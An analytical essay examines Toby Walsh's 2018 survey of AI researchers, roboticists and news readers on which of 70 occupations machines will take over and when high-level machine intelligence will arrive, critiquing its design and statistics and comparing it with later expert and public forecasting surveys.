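# Toby Walsh's 2018 survey of AI researchers, roboticists and the public on automation

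## What the survey asked, and who answered

In an early 2017 survey, readers of a news website expected machines to take over more occupations within two decades than AI researchers and roboticists did. The readers also expected machines to match people at most professions more than twenty years sooner than the two expert groups did. The AI researchers' and roboticists' answers barely differed.

Toby Walsh based both findings in *Expert and Non-expert Opinion About Technological Unemployment* (2018) on answers from 849 people. Walsh is a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of New South Wales in Sydney. His paper is part of a long debate about technological unemployment, the loss of jobs to machines. By 2017 a figure from Oxford dominated that debate, and the survey is hard to follow without it.

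### The Oxford study behind the 70 occupations

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated that 47% of US employment was in occupations at high risk of automation. They started from O\*NET, a US Labor Department database that describes the tasks and abilities each occupation requires. Drawing on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department, they and a group of machine learning researchers read the descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled each by hand as automatable or not, choosing only occupations they felt sure about. They labelled 37 as automatable, including cashiers, taxi drivers and paralegals, and 33 as not automatable, including surgeons, clergy, plumbers and waiters.

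A statistical model then extended these labels to 702 occupations. It describes each occupation by nine O\*NET scores for things that Frey and Osborne expected to be hard for machines, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. From the 70 labelled cases, the model estimates a number *f* for any combination of the nine scores, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)) turns *f* into a probability, so that *f* = 0 means even odds. Occupations above 0.7 counted as high-risk, and the workers in them made up the 47%. At that cut-off, the model's classification differs from the hand label in nine of the 70 cases, including waiters, whom the Oxford group had labelled safe but the model gave a probability of 94%.

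Frey and Osborne were more careful about timing than most people who quoted them. They wrote that the high-risk jobs could be automated "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and they did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated.

All of this rests on 70 judgements by a small group of people. To test the model, Frey and Osborne trained it on a random half of the judgements, compared its predictions with the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. It averaged 0.894 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But that only shows that the judgements follow a consistent pattern in the nine scores. If the group consistently overestimated what machines could do, the model would reproduce that error and score just as well.

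Walsh gave the same 70 occupations to much larger groups and asked them to sort the list. He did not retrain the model on the new answers, and he left converting occupations into shares of the workforce to later work. A count of 31 at-risk occupations out of 70 therefore does not mean that 44% of jobs are at risk.

Walsh's question differed from the Oxford group's. The Oxford group asked whether "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" could perform a job's tasks, given enough data, and labelled the job 1 only if the equipment could perform every task. The group added the time frame of a decade or two afterwards. Walsh describes the labels as yes-or-no verdicts on the next two decades, and he asked his respondents for the same kind of verdict. In his survey, an occupation was at risk if a respondent expected machines to take it over by about 2037. Someone who thought that machines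 could not drive a taxi in 2013 but would be able to by 2035 should answer no to the Oxford question and yes to Walsh's. Read literally, Walsh's question is easier to say yes to, which makes it more striking that both expert groups ended up well below 37.

### The question about machine intelligence

Walsh also asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, meaning a computer that can do the work of most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The definition comes from Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which reports a poll of 170 people in 2012 and 2013. Their median dates were 2022 for a 10% chance of HLMI, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%.

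Walsh reused the question for three reasons. Deep learning had made conspicuous progress since 2013, and keeping the same definition would show whether forecasts had changed. He also suspected that the earlier sample was biased towards early dates, because 72 of the 170 respondents had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, a specialty whose members are trying to build such machines, while only 29 came from a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI. Finally, he wanted to see whether people who were cautious in predicting HLMI were also cautious in predicting the automation of jobs. Oren Etzioni's 2016 poll, with replies from 80 fellows of the main American AI society, was more recent. It was of little use to Walsh because it asked about superintelligence and offered only four answers, the last two being "more than 25 years" and "never".

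Walsh borrowed his definition from Müller and Bostrom, who had pointed out that it was ambiguous. "Most professions" could mean most entries on a list of professions, or the professions in which most people work. Walsh kept the wording but seems not to have kept everything else about the question. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, a condition Walsh does not mention in his paper, and let them pick any year up to 5000.

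### Three groups of respondents

The survey ran from 20 January to 5 February 2017. The 200 AI experts had published at AAAI 2015 or IJCAI 2011, two selective conferences. The 101 robotics experts were authors at ICRA 2016, a leading robotics conference, or robotics and automation Fellows of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body. The 548 non-experts followed a link in an article about a poker-playing program. The article appeared on The Conversation, a nonprofit site where academics write for general readers.

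Walsh gives no response rate for either expert group. According to the preprint, *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017), he sent questionnaires to roboticists until at least 100 had replied, a detail missing from the journal version. The figure of 101 therefore reflects a target, and readers cannot tell how many roboticists he invited to reach it.

This matters because people's willingness to answer a survey can be related to their opinions. Müller and Bostrom reported 170 replies from 549 people (31%), with rates between 10% and 65% across their groups. The artificial general intelligence group had the highest rate, which Walsh reasonably used to question their results. Readers of his own paper can't check his experts in the same way.

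The non-experts were not a random sample of the public, since they had chosen to read an article about AI and then to fill in a long form about it. Walsh also gives demographic figures: 85% had a degree, 59% were under 44, 40% reported an income of $100,000 or more, 36% were in Australia and 29% were in the United States. These figures probably describe the website's audience, although AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey*, a summary of the results by a group that collects AI forecasts, presents them as data on the respondents. Walsh introduces them as facts about "the readers of The Conversation", none of the eight questions he describes is about age, education or income, and the country shares match the site's general readership figures for 2018. The 548 who answered may have been older or more technical than the usual reader.

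### Eight questions

Seven of the eight questions each listed ten occupations in random order, with a link beside each one to a description of the work. Walsh built the sets from the Oxford model's probabilities. The first set had the five occupations the model rated most at risk and the five it rated least at risk, the second had the next five from each end, and so on towards the middle. He used this order to make the start easy, so that people would not give up.

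The sets can be reconstructed from the ranking in Frey and Osborne's appendix. The first set included physicians, dentists, social service managers, preschool teachers and clergy, whose probabilities of automation were all below 1%, and insurance underwriters, data entry keyers, loan officers, credit analysts and claims adjusters, all at 98% or 99%. By the seventh set, only the middle of the ranking was left, with probabilities from 43% to 77%: economists, cost estimators, transport managers, market research analysts, motorboat operators, bus drivers, delivery drivers, maids, civil engineering technicians and dishwashers.

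One drawback of this design is that people reached the hardest cases when they were most tired. Another is that at least the early sets each contained five obvious yeses and five obvious noes, and a respondent who kept splitting every set evenly would finish with 35 occupations at risk. It is unknown whether many people did this, but 35 is within the range of the group averages.

The eighth question asked by what year there would be a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that HLMI had arrived. For each probability, respondents chose from 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never".

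None of those options is 2061, which Walsh reports as the AI experts' median 50% date. He got such years by interpolation. Take some invented shares: 40% of a group answer 2050 or earlier, and 63% answer 2075 or earlier. The halfway respondent then sits somewhere between the two dates. Getting from 40% to 50% takes 10 of the 23 percentage points that separate them, so the median lies 10/23 of the way along the 25-year gap:

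2050 + 25 × 10/23 ≈ 2061

The calculation assumes that the people who ticked 2075 were thinking of dates spread evenly between 2050 and 2075. They may instead have ticked the option nearest their date, in which case 2075 covers anything from about 2062 to 2087, and the same invented shares give a median near 2073. The published years look much more precise than the answers they were calculated from.

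The median 90% dates for the two expert groups are 2109 and 2118. To interpolate between 2100 and "after 2100", Walsh must have assigned a year to the latter, but the paper never states it. Suppose, again with invented shares, that 46% of a group answer 2100 or earlier and another 30% answer "after 2100". The median is 2103 if "after 2100" means 2125, and 2113 if it means 2200. The reported medians do establish that fewer than half of each expert group chose 2100 or an earlier year.

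The answer "never" also makes the survey harder to compare with the older poll. Walsh's charts show it as the last step of the distribution, so these answers apparently count towards the median and push it later. Müller and Bostrom left "never" answers, which made up 16.5% of the total at the 90% level, out of their averages.

### The results

The table below gives Walsh's figures for the three groups. The first three columns of results show the number of occupations at risk out of 70, and the last three show median dates for HLMI.

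| Group | Sample size for occupations | Mean at risk | Median at risk | Standard deviation | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 101 | 29.0 | 29 | 10.1 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| AI experts | 200 | 31.1 | 33 | 10.8 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Non-experts | 473 | 36.5 | 37 | 10.9 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

Walsh used t-tests to compare the groups' mean numbers of occupations. A t-test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really differ. That probability was below 0.0001 for the non-experts compared with either expert group, and 0.096 between the two expert groups, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. He reports no t-tests for the HLMI dates.

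Although the p-value is tiny, the non-experts' mean is only 5.4 occupations above that of the AI experts, about half a standard deviation. The groups therefore overlap heavily, and many readers must have been more cautious than the typical AI researcher. The two groups' dates look further apart, but the half-century gap Walsh describes in the 90% column depends on the year he used for "after 2100", which he doesn't state, so that gap can only safely be put at forty years or more.

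Walsh points out that the non-experts' median of 37 equals the number of occupations the Oxford group had labelled at risk. This does not show that the non-experts chose the same occupations.

The paper gives two different 95% confidence intervals for the AI experts' mean of 31.1 occupations: 29.6 to 32.6 in the text and 29.9 to 32.6 in the table. The text is right, because with a standard deviation of 10.8 and 200 people, the margin is 1.96 × 10.8/√200, or about 1.5 on each side of the mean. The preprint has the same mismatch, and no conclusion depends on it.

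The missing non-experts are a bigger concern. Walsh counts 548 responses from readers of The Conversation, but the occupation results cover only 473 of them, and he does not explain the missing 75. AI Impacts also noticed the discrepancy and could not account for it. Presumably those readers quit partway through the seven sets, which Walsh had ordered the questions to prevent. If so, the occupation figures cover only the readers who finished. Walsh also does not report how many of the 548 answered the last question, so the sample size for the non-experts' HLMI dates is unknown.

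## Why non-experts expected automation sooner

The average non-expert classified 5.4 more occupations as at risk of automation than the average AI expert did, and 7.5 more than the average roboticist. These gaps are about 0.5 and 0.7 standard deviations. The median year by which non-experts expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 22 years earlier than the AI experts' and 26 years earlier than the roboticists'.

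Non-experts may have expected automation sooner because they knew less about AI, but Walsh did not measure anyone's knowledge. CIO's *Public fear of AI job disruption outstrips expert opinion*, a trade-press report on the survey, summed up the result as "More knowledge, less fear". Walsh compared published researchers with people who had followed a link from a news site, and AI Impacts noted that he seems not to have asked those readers about their expertise. The two groups also differed in how he recruited them and in what they had just read, and either difference could have widened the gap.

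### The jobs they disagreed about

In an analysis he added after the preprint, Walsh pooled the two expert groups and looked for the occupations on which non-experts differed from them most.

| Occupation | Experts who saw it as at risk | Non-experts who saw it as at risk | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economist | 12% | 39% | 27 |
| Electrical engineer | 6% | 33% | 27 |
| Civil engineer | 6% | 30% | 24 |
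| Technical writer | 31% | 54% | 23 |

The gap was around 20 points for law clerks, market research analysts, marketing specialists, lawyers, physicians and surgeons. All ten are professional or office jobs. Even so, most non-experts agreed with the experts that economists and both kinds of engineer were safe. Technical writer is the only job in the table that most non-experts expected machines to take over.

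These ten jobs account for more than a third of the overall gap. A group's average count is the sum of its percentages across the 70 occupations, so a 27-point difference on economists adds 0.27 of an occupation. The experts' combined average, weighted by group size, is 30.4, which is 6.1 below the non-experts'. The four jobs in the table contribute about 1.0 of that difference and the other six about 1.2. The remaining 60 occupations contribute the other 3.9, an average of 6.5 points each. Non-experts were therefore slightly more likely to say yes across the list as a whole, and much more likely to say yes for a handful of professions.

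Walsh sided with the experts on all four jobs in the table, partly because the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expected employment in each to grow over the following decade. These projections are weak support because they covered only half of the survey's twenty years and were about employment, which can grow even as machines become able to do the work.

### Walsh's explanation

Walsh made a better argument based on what the jobs involve. The O\*NET description of an electrical engineer's work includes designing instruments and coordinating their manufacture, and he thought machines would take over only a few parts of it, such as technical drawing, within two decades. A non-expert who sees a program do the drawing may conclude that the whole job will soon be automated. Researchers who have spent years on robot manipulation, common-sense reasoning or language understanding, where Walsh thought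 machines struggled most, are more likely to consider the engineer's other tasks.

The pattern of disagreement fits this explanation well. Engineers, lawyers and doctors all combine routine tasks with open-ended ones, so whether someone thinks these jobs are at risk depends on how hard they think the open-ended tasks are to automate. The experts still put about 30 of the 70 occupations at risk, so they were not dismissive of automation in general.

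Walsh found that respondents who gave a later date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) named fewer occupations as at risk of automation. He concluded that the experts' caution in predicting job automation "can be explained by their expectation" that HLMI was further off.

The data Walsh reports can't establish that, within each group, the date people gave was related to the number of occupations they thought were at risk of automation. He plots a single trend that apparently covers all the respondents together, and the groups differed on both questions. If every expert had answered 2063 and 30 occupations, and every non-expert 2039 and 36, there would be no relationship between the two answers within either group. The combined chart would still slope downwards, because the experts gave later dates and fewer occupations.

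A better check would compare experts and non-experts who gave the same HLMI date. Differences in HLMI dates could account for the gap if, among respondents who chose 2050, both groups named about the same number of occupations, but not if the non-experts still named six more. Walsh had the data for this comparison but does not report it.

Even a favourable result would not show which answer influenced the other. The HLMI question came last, so someone who had just ticked 40 occupations may have picked an early date to be consistent. The two questions also overlap, since a person who expects machines to take over most of a long list of jobs by 2037 has nearly given an HLMI date already. A late HLMI date therefore seems more likely to reflect the same caution as the answers about jobs than to cause it.

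The overlap may help explain why a modest gap in the number of occupations accompanied such a large gap in dates. The non-experts' median of 37 is just over half of the list, and the AI experts' median of 33 is just under half. The list is not a fair sample of professions, but if people treated it as one, the typical non-expert would expect HLMI by about 2037, and the typical AI expert would expect it later, depending on how quickly the harder jobs were automated.

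### The article that recruited the readers

A rival explanation is that the way the non-experts found the survey influenced their answers. They came to it through Walsh's own article, "Know when to fold 'em: AI beats world's top poker players", which The Conversation published and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reprinted.

In the article that invited readers to take the survey, Walsh reported that Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, was about to finish a three-week match against four leading professionals more than $1 million ahead in notional winnings. He also mentioned earlier machine victories at backgammon, chess and Go, and wrote that the list of narrow tasks in which AI was starting to take over was growing "almost weekly". Just before the invitation, he quoted the Oxford estimate that 47% of US jobs were at risk. In the paragraph after it, he named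 taxi drivers, truck drivers, radiographers and professional poker players as clearly under threat.

An article like this could attract people already impressed by AI and could impress them further just before they answered. Walsh does not describe his invitation to the experts, so it is unclear whether they read anything comparable.

The non-experts' median of 37 matches the Oxford group's count, but this is very weak evidence for this explanation because other candidate numbers are also in the thirties. The count isn't in the article, which instead gives a figure of 47%. That is 33 out of 70, the same as the AI experts' median. Splitting every set evenly would have given 35.

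In the article, Walsh also cautioned that computers would need a few more years to play poker well against several opponents, that the Oxford study had limitations, and that technology would create jobs as well as destroy them. He did not mention economists or engineers, the jobs on which readers and experts differed most, and none of the jobs he did name is among the ten largest gaps he reported. The article could still have influenced readers' answers about the jobs he named, since the experts may have put taxi drivers at risk too, leaving little room for a difference. But if it influenced readers, it probably did so by making AI seem more capable in general. Measuring such an effect cleanly would have required giving some readers the survey without the article.

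### Early dates without the article

Other members of the public gave early dates without reading anything by Walsh. *High-level machine intelligence*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, reports the forecasts of 2,000 Americans surveyed by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe in 2018. The Americans' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2026, thirteen years earlier than the equivalent date for Walsh's non-experts.

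The two dates are not directly comparable. Zhang and Dafoe defined HLMI more strictly than Walsh did. Their definition required machines to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human, while his required them only to match a typical person at most professions. Walsh also gave respondents a probability and asked for a year, whereas Zhang and Dafoe gave them a year and asked for a probability. The median answers to Zhang and Dafoe's question were 54% for 2028, 70% for 2038 and 88% for 2068.

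GovAI turned these answers into a date by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three probabilities and averaging the curves. The average crosses 50% in 2026, two years before the earliest date in the question, so the exact year depends on the shape of the fitted curves. Many people who had no idea may also have written something near 50% to mean "who knows", which this format counts as an even chance of HLMI within ten years. Equally unsure respondents to Walsh's survey had to choose from a list of dates that ended in "never".

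The stricter definition should have produced later dates, which makes the early ones more surprising. In a July 2017 pilot on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, the survey team asked about computers with the intelligence of an average human. The median probability was 44% by 2027 and 62% by 2037, slightly lower than in the main survey even though the target sounds easier. GovAI sees this as a reason to doubt that definitions explain the gap between public and expert forecasts, and suggests that the public doesn't pay much attention to definitions.

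Even so, these results count strongly against the idea that the article caused the early HLMI dates. The typical American in the sample put the chance of HLMI by 2038 at 70%, while Walsh's typical reader put it at 50% by 2039, so the readers were, if anything, more cautious. This comparison covers only the dates, because Zhang and Dafoe's forecasts do not include a list of occupations. The article could still have increased the number of jobs that readers considered at risk.

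GovAI's survey also allows a small test of whether technical knowledge makes people more cautious, because its sample included 195 people with degrees in computer science or engineering. Their median probability of HLMI by 2028 was 50%, compared with 54% for everyone else. Both medians were 70% for 2038, and the graduates looked clearly more doubtful only for 2068, at 73% compared with 88%. GovAI notes that they still expected HLMI much sooner than AI researchers did, so if knowledge explains the gap between researchers and the public, a general technical education supplies little of that knowledge.

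The public does not always expect human-level AI soon. In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) report a 2024 survey sent to a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults, of whom 1,026 replied. They first asked whether AI would lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans. Only 28.4% thought so, and those who did generally expected it to take more than 20 years. "All types of jobs" is a demanding standard, and a yes-or-no question lets sceptics simply answer no. More respondents, 40.9%, expected AI to cause mass unemployment. Differences this large make it risky to treat any one poll as the public's view of AI timelines.

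### When experts expect more than the public

In several later surveys, experts expected automation sooner than non-experts did, which suggests that expertise by itself does not make people cautious.

In the closest later match to Walsh's occupation questions, the public still expected more disruption overall than experts did. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 authors and presenters from AI conferences. In August 2024, 64% of the public thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of the experts, who answered between August and October. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of AI data, adds that 19% of the experts and 5% of the public expected more jobs. These questions covered the whole labour market,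 however, so an expert who expected machines to take over half of today's occupations could still answer that new work would make up the difference.

Questions about particular occupations are closer to Walsh's, and the answers are mixed. About three-quarters of both the experts and the public told McClain and colleagues that there would be fewer jobs for cashiers. For truck drivers, 62% of the experts expected fewer jobs, compared with 33% of the public. The public was more likely to expect job losses among musicians, teachers and doctors. Doctors therefore fit the 2017 pattern, but lawyers do not. Stanford HAI reports that experts saw a greater risk for lawyers than the public did, whereas in Walsh's survey the non-experts saw the greater risk, by about 20 points.

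The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has asked more precise questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's panel, which began with 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The experts' median forecast was that AI would assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, compared with 10% for the public, according to Stanford HAI. On questions about AI capabilities where the two groups differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time.

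The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers questions asked in April and May 2026, including when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median date was 2030 for experts, 2037 for the public, and 2028 for superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events.

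This question is much narrower than Walsh's. It concerns one kind of work, and a published benchmark already tracked progress on it. When the survey opened, the best model could complete tasks about an hour and a half long at that success rate, and a person who follows AI closely would know how fast that length had been rising. Walsh asked about entire occupations, many of them physical, for which no such measure existed.

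The same experts were much less bullish about the replacement of whole professions. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

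The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it is too early to serve as a 50% date in Walsh's sense. With an 80% chance of arrival before 2100, the overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.50/0.80). That is halfway between the 50% point in 2050 and the 75% point in 2065, which gives a date of about 2057. This is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions, but it is close to the 2061 date from Walsh's AI experts, who had an easier standard in mind. The institute's account gives no AGI date for the public.

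The 2026 experts expected fast progress on software tasks but still thought the replacement of professions was decades away. This fits part of Walsh's explanation. People who know the field can be impressed by a system's benchmark results and still doubt that it will soon do an entire job.

The largest gap in the opposite direction to Walsh's is between staff at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and US adults. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of staff and 39% of adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff thought that by then AI could do at least 80% of their current work, compared with 5% of US workers.

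Anthropic's employees are unusual experts because they chose to work at a company trying to build very capable AI, and many have a financial stake in its success. People answering the question about their own work are also describing different jobs, so a software engineer and a nurse can give very different answers and both be right. Walsh asked everyone about the same 70 occupations, which makes his comparison fairer on this point.

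Even so, the Anthropic results are evidence against a simple link between knowledge and caution. According to a Korean-language summary on the PyTorchKR forum, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about what would come next. Sacher and colleagues also found that, among people who used AI at work, 59% of staff said it cut a task to a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26% of US adults.

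Experience could explain both the old gap and the new one. People working in AI or robotics in 2017 saw systems fail at things a child can do, while by 2026 they saw them improve every few months. The Forecasting Research Institute has some evidence that people close to the field revise their views faster. It asked twice, nine months apart, how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where the technology of a decade and the technology of a century are one level apart. Among people who answered both times, the average rose by 0.39 of a level for superforecasters, 0.20 for experts and 0.07 for the public. If experience is the explanation, Walsh's experts were cautious more because of the state of AI in 2017 than because they were experts. Asking researchers and the public about the same 70 occupations again would test this directly.

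## Whether roboticists and AI researchers disagreed

Walsh found no significant difference between the roboticists and the AI researchers. The average roboticist classed 29.0 of the 70 occupations as at risk, and the average AI researcher classed 31.1 (t-test, p = 0.096). So he combined the two groups when he compared experts with readers job by job.

If the two fields agreed, their shared forecast would be more useful because it would depend less on which kind of expert was asked. Roboticists deal with motors, grippers and sensors that fail in messy surroundings, while many AI researchers never work with a physical machine.

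### The case for agreement

The gap of 2.1 occupations is small. It amounts to three percentage points on the average occupation, or a fifth of a standard deviation. The two groups' median estimates of when there will be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) are only four years apart.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) relied on this closeness in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which surveyed 352 authors from NIPS and ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences, in May and June 2016. The researchers worried that these authors might not represent AI as a whole. To address this, they compared their respondents' date of 2057 with Walsh's 50% dates, 2065 for roboticists and 2061 for AI experts, and concluded that their findings on HLMI held outside machine learning.

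The 2057 figure is puzzling because "When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?" has a headline result of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years of 2016, which is 2061. The paper describes its comparison with Walsh as one between medians, so 2057 may be the median of individual answers, while the headline figure comes from averaging fitted curves, as in GovAI's survey. Both figures are close to Walsh's, and 2061 is the same as the figure for his AI experts.

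But the two surveys defined HLMI differently. Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines would do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", a much stricter standard than Walsh's. They call the two questions "almost identical" in their main text, but in their supplement they describe their own definition as more demanding and point out that easier definitions should produce earlier dates. If the machine learning researchers they surveyed had shared the views of Walsh's experts, those researchers should have given later dates. They did not, so either they were more optimistic or neither group paid much attention to the definition.

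The wording of the question can greatly change the forecast. In their 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about the "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. This is described in almost the same way as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but the forecast was 122 years away, compared with 45 for HLMI. Walsh's question was also about professions, and it came after a list of 70 occupations, yet his experts' dates are more than 70 years earlier than the 2016 forecast for full automation of labor.

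The surveys also differed in format. Walsh named a probability and asked for a year. Grace and colleagues did the same for some respondents, but gave the others a year and asked for a probability, then averaged the two sets of forecasts. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that naming the year produced later forecasts in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. In 2023, respondents put HLMI 34 years away when given a year and 17 years away when given a probability. In Walsh's format alone, the 2016 respondents would presumably have given a date before 2061, which again makes them look more optimistic than his experts. The close match in dates is therefore weak evidence that the groups agreed.

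### What the test could detect

Walsh's own comparison does not have these problems, since both expert groups answered the same questions. Its weakness is the number of respondents. His published averages and standard deviations are enough to reconstruct the test, starting with the standard error of the gap:

√(10.1²/101 + 10.8²/200) ≈ 1.26 occupations

The gap between roboticists and AI researchers was 2.1 occupations, with a standard error of 1.26. The standard error is roughly how far the gap would move by chance if Walsh repeated the survey with new respondents from the same two fields. The gap is about 1.7 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.10, in line with Walsh's. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 4.6 occupations.

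The best estimate of the gap is the 2.1 occupations Walsh observed, with the roboticists more cautious. "Not significant" means only that zero is inside that interval. The interval also includes four, and a true gap of 4.2 occupations would fit the result as well as no gap would, because both are 2.1 away from what Walsh observed. The test therefore doesn't show that the groups agree.

If the true gap is 2.1 occupations, a repeat of the survey with groups of this size would find a significant difference about 38% of the time, because the observed gap would have to exceed about 2.5. This figure adds little to the p-value, since both are calculated from the same observed gap. The gap that the survey would detect 80% of the time, the usual target, is more informative. It depends only on the group sizes and the spread of the answers, and it is about 3.5 occupations.

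With only 200 AI experts, the chance of detecting a gap of 2.1 would have stayed just under 80% however many roboticists replied, because the experts' average was too uncertain. Two groups of about 390 would have reached 80%. Walsh does not connect his target of at least 100 roboticists to the size of difference he wanted to detect.

To show that the two groups agreed, Walsh would have needed a different kind of test, in which he chose a gap too small to matter and then showed that he could rule out anything larger from his data. By the usual standard for such tests, the smallest gap he could have chosen and still passed is about 4.2 occupations. That is hard to call negligible when one of his main findings is a gap of 5.4 between AI experts and non-experts.

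The experts probably differed less from each other than from the public, but the survey doesn't firmly establish this. The AI experts' average is 2.1 above the roboticists' and 5.4 below the non-experts'. The second gap is 3.3 larger than the first, with a standard error of about 1.9, so the 95% interval for the difference between the gaps runs from −0.4 to 7.0. The gaps are therefore less clearly different than they look from their p-values, which are 0.096 for the first and below 0.0001 for the second.

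The medians are also further apart than the means, at 29 and 33 occupations, and Walsh did not test that difference.

### The dates for machine intelligence

The roboticists were more cautious than the AI experts about HLMI at two of the three probability levels. Their median date was four years later for a 50% chance and nine years later for a 90% chance, but two years earlier for a 10% chance. Their medians therefore span 85 years, compared with 74 for the AI experts.

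Perhaps roboticists allow for a quick breakthrough in software but expect the physical side to take longer. The dates are weak support for this, because Walsh did not test them for significance, and at each of the three levels both groups' medians fall between the same two neighbouring answers on his form, so they differ only through interpolation.

The four-year difference between the two groups' medians at the 50% level could come down to a few answers. Suppose a quarter of each group ticked 2075. The medians would then imply that 39% of the AI experts and 35% of the roboticists ticked 2050 or earlier. That gap would close if four roboticists changed their answers, and chance alone would typically produce a gap of about six percentage points between groups this size.

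The two groups could also have differed in ways unrelated to their fields. In the 2016 survey, respondents with first degrees from Asia put HLMI 30 years away, while those with first degrees from North America put it 74 years away. Grace and colleagues used this contrast to argue that the few years between their forecast date and Walsh's did not indicate a real difference between groups of experts.

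The same contrast makes it harder to conclude from their similar forecasts that Walsh's roboticists and AI experts agreed, because he does not say where they trained. If the share with Asian degrees was ten percentage points lower among the roboticists, that alone could make their forecast roughly four years later (a tenth of 44). The opposite mix could hide a real disagreement. The difference extends beyond HLMI, as the Asian-trained respondents also expected machines to be able to replace retail salespeople about ten years sooner than the North Americans did.

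Seniority is less of a concern in comparing the two groups. Walsh's roboticists included Fellows of the IEEE, who tend to be well established, but in the 2016 survey neither seniority nor citation count predicted when respondents expected high-level machine intelligence.

### Manual jobs

Any disagreement between roboticists and AI researchers would most likely be about particular jobs. If Walsh was right that experts were cautious because they knew which tasks were hard for machines, roboticists should have been especially doubtful about jobs that need manual skill, and AI researchers about jobs that need language or judgement. The survey's 70 occupations would have been a good test of this, since they include plumbers, dishwashers, maids and waiters as well as economists and lawyers.

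Walsh's figures for individual occupations can't show whether roboticists and AI researchers disagreed about particular jobs, because they pool the two groups, and two-thirds of the pool are AI researchers. The totals for each group can't show it either, because differences in opposite directions cancel out. In an invented example, 25 of the 70 jobs are mainly manual, and roboticists are 20 percentage points less likely than AI researchers to put each of them at risk. This lowers the roboticists' average by 5 occupations. They are also about 6 points more likely to put each of the other 45 jobs at risk, which raises their average by 2.9. The net difference is 2.1 occupations, the same as Walsh found, even though the groups in the example disagree sharply about manual work.

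Roboticists could instead be more willing than AI researchers to believe that a machine will clean a hotel room, because they see prototypes years before anyone else does. Walsh had every respondent's answer for every occupation, so he could have split the experts' answers by field without collecting new data.

### Where specialism did matter

One kind of specialist does stand out in the 2012–2013 poll from which Walsh took his HLMI question. Müller and Bostrom reported its results separately for four groups: people at two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, members of the Greek AI association, and authors from a list of the 100 most cited in the field. The dates in the table are medians except in the last column.

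| Group | Replies | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date | Mean 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 2073 |
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 2092 |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 2097 |
| Most-cited authors | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 2072 |

The median AGI specialist gave a 50% date eight to ten years earlier than the other groups. This difference is less reliable than it looks. The Greek researchers had the earliest 10% date, and the mean 50% dates of the AGI specialists and the most-cited authors are only a year apart. A few very late dates raise all the means, but the AGI group evidently gave its share of them. The groups are also even smaller than Walsh's.

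Müller and Bostrom found a much wider gap when they asked what would happen after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The median estimate among AGI specialists was a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI, compared with 50% among the most-cited authors.

Walsh had suspected that AGI specialists would lean towards early dates for HLMI. Choosing to specialise in AGI partly reflects an opinion about when HLMI will arrive. Roboticists can work on robot arms without holding a view about HLMI, so there is less reason to expect them to lean in either direction.

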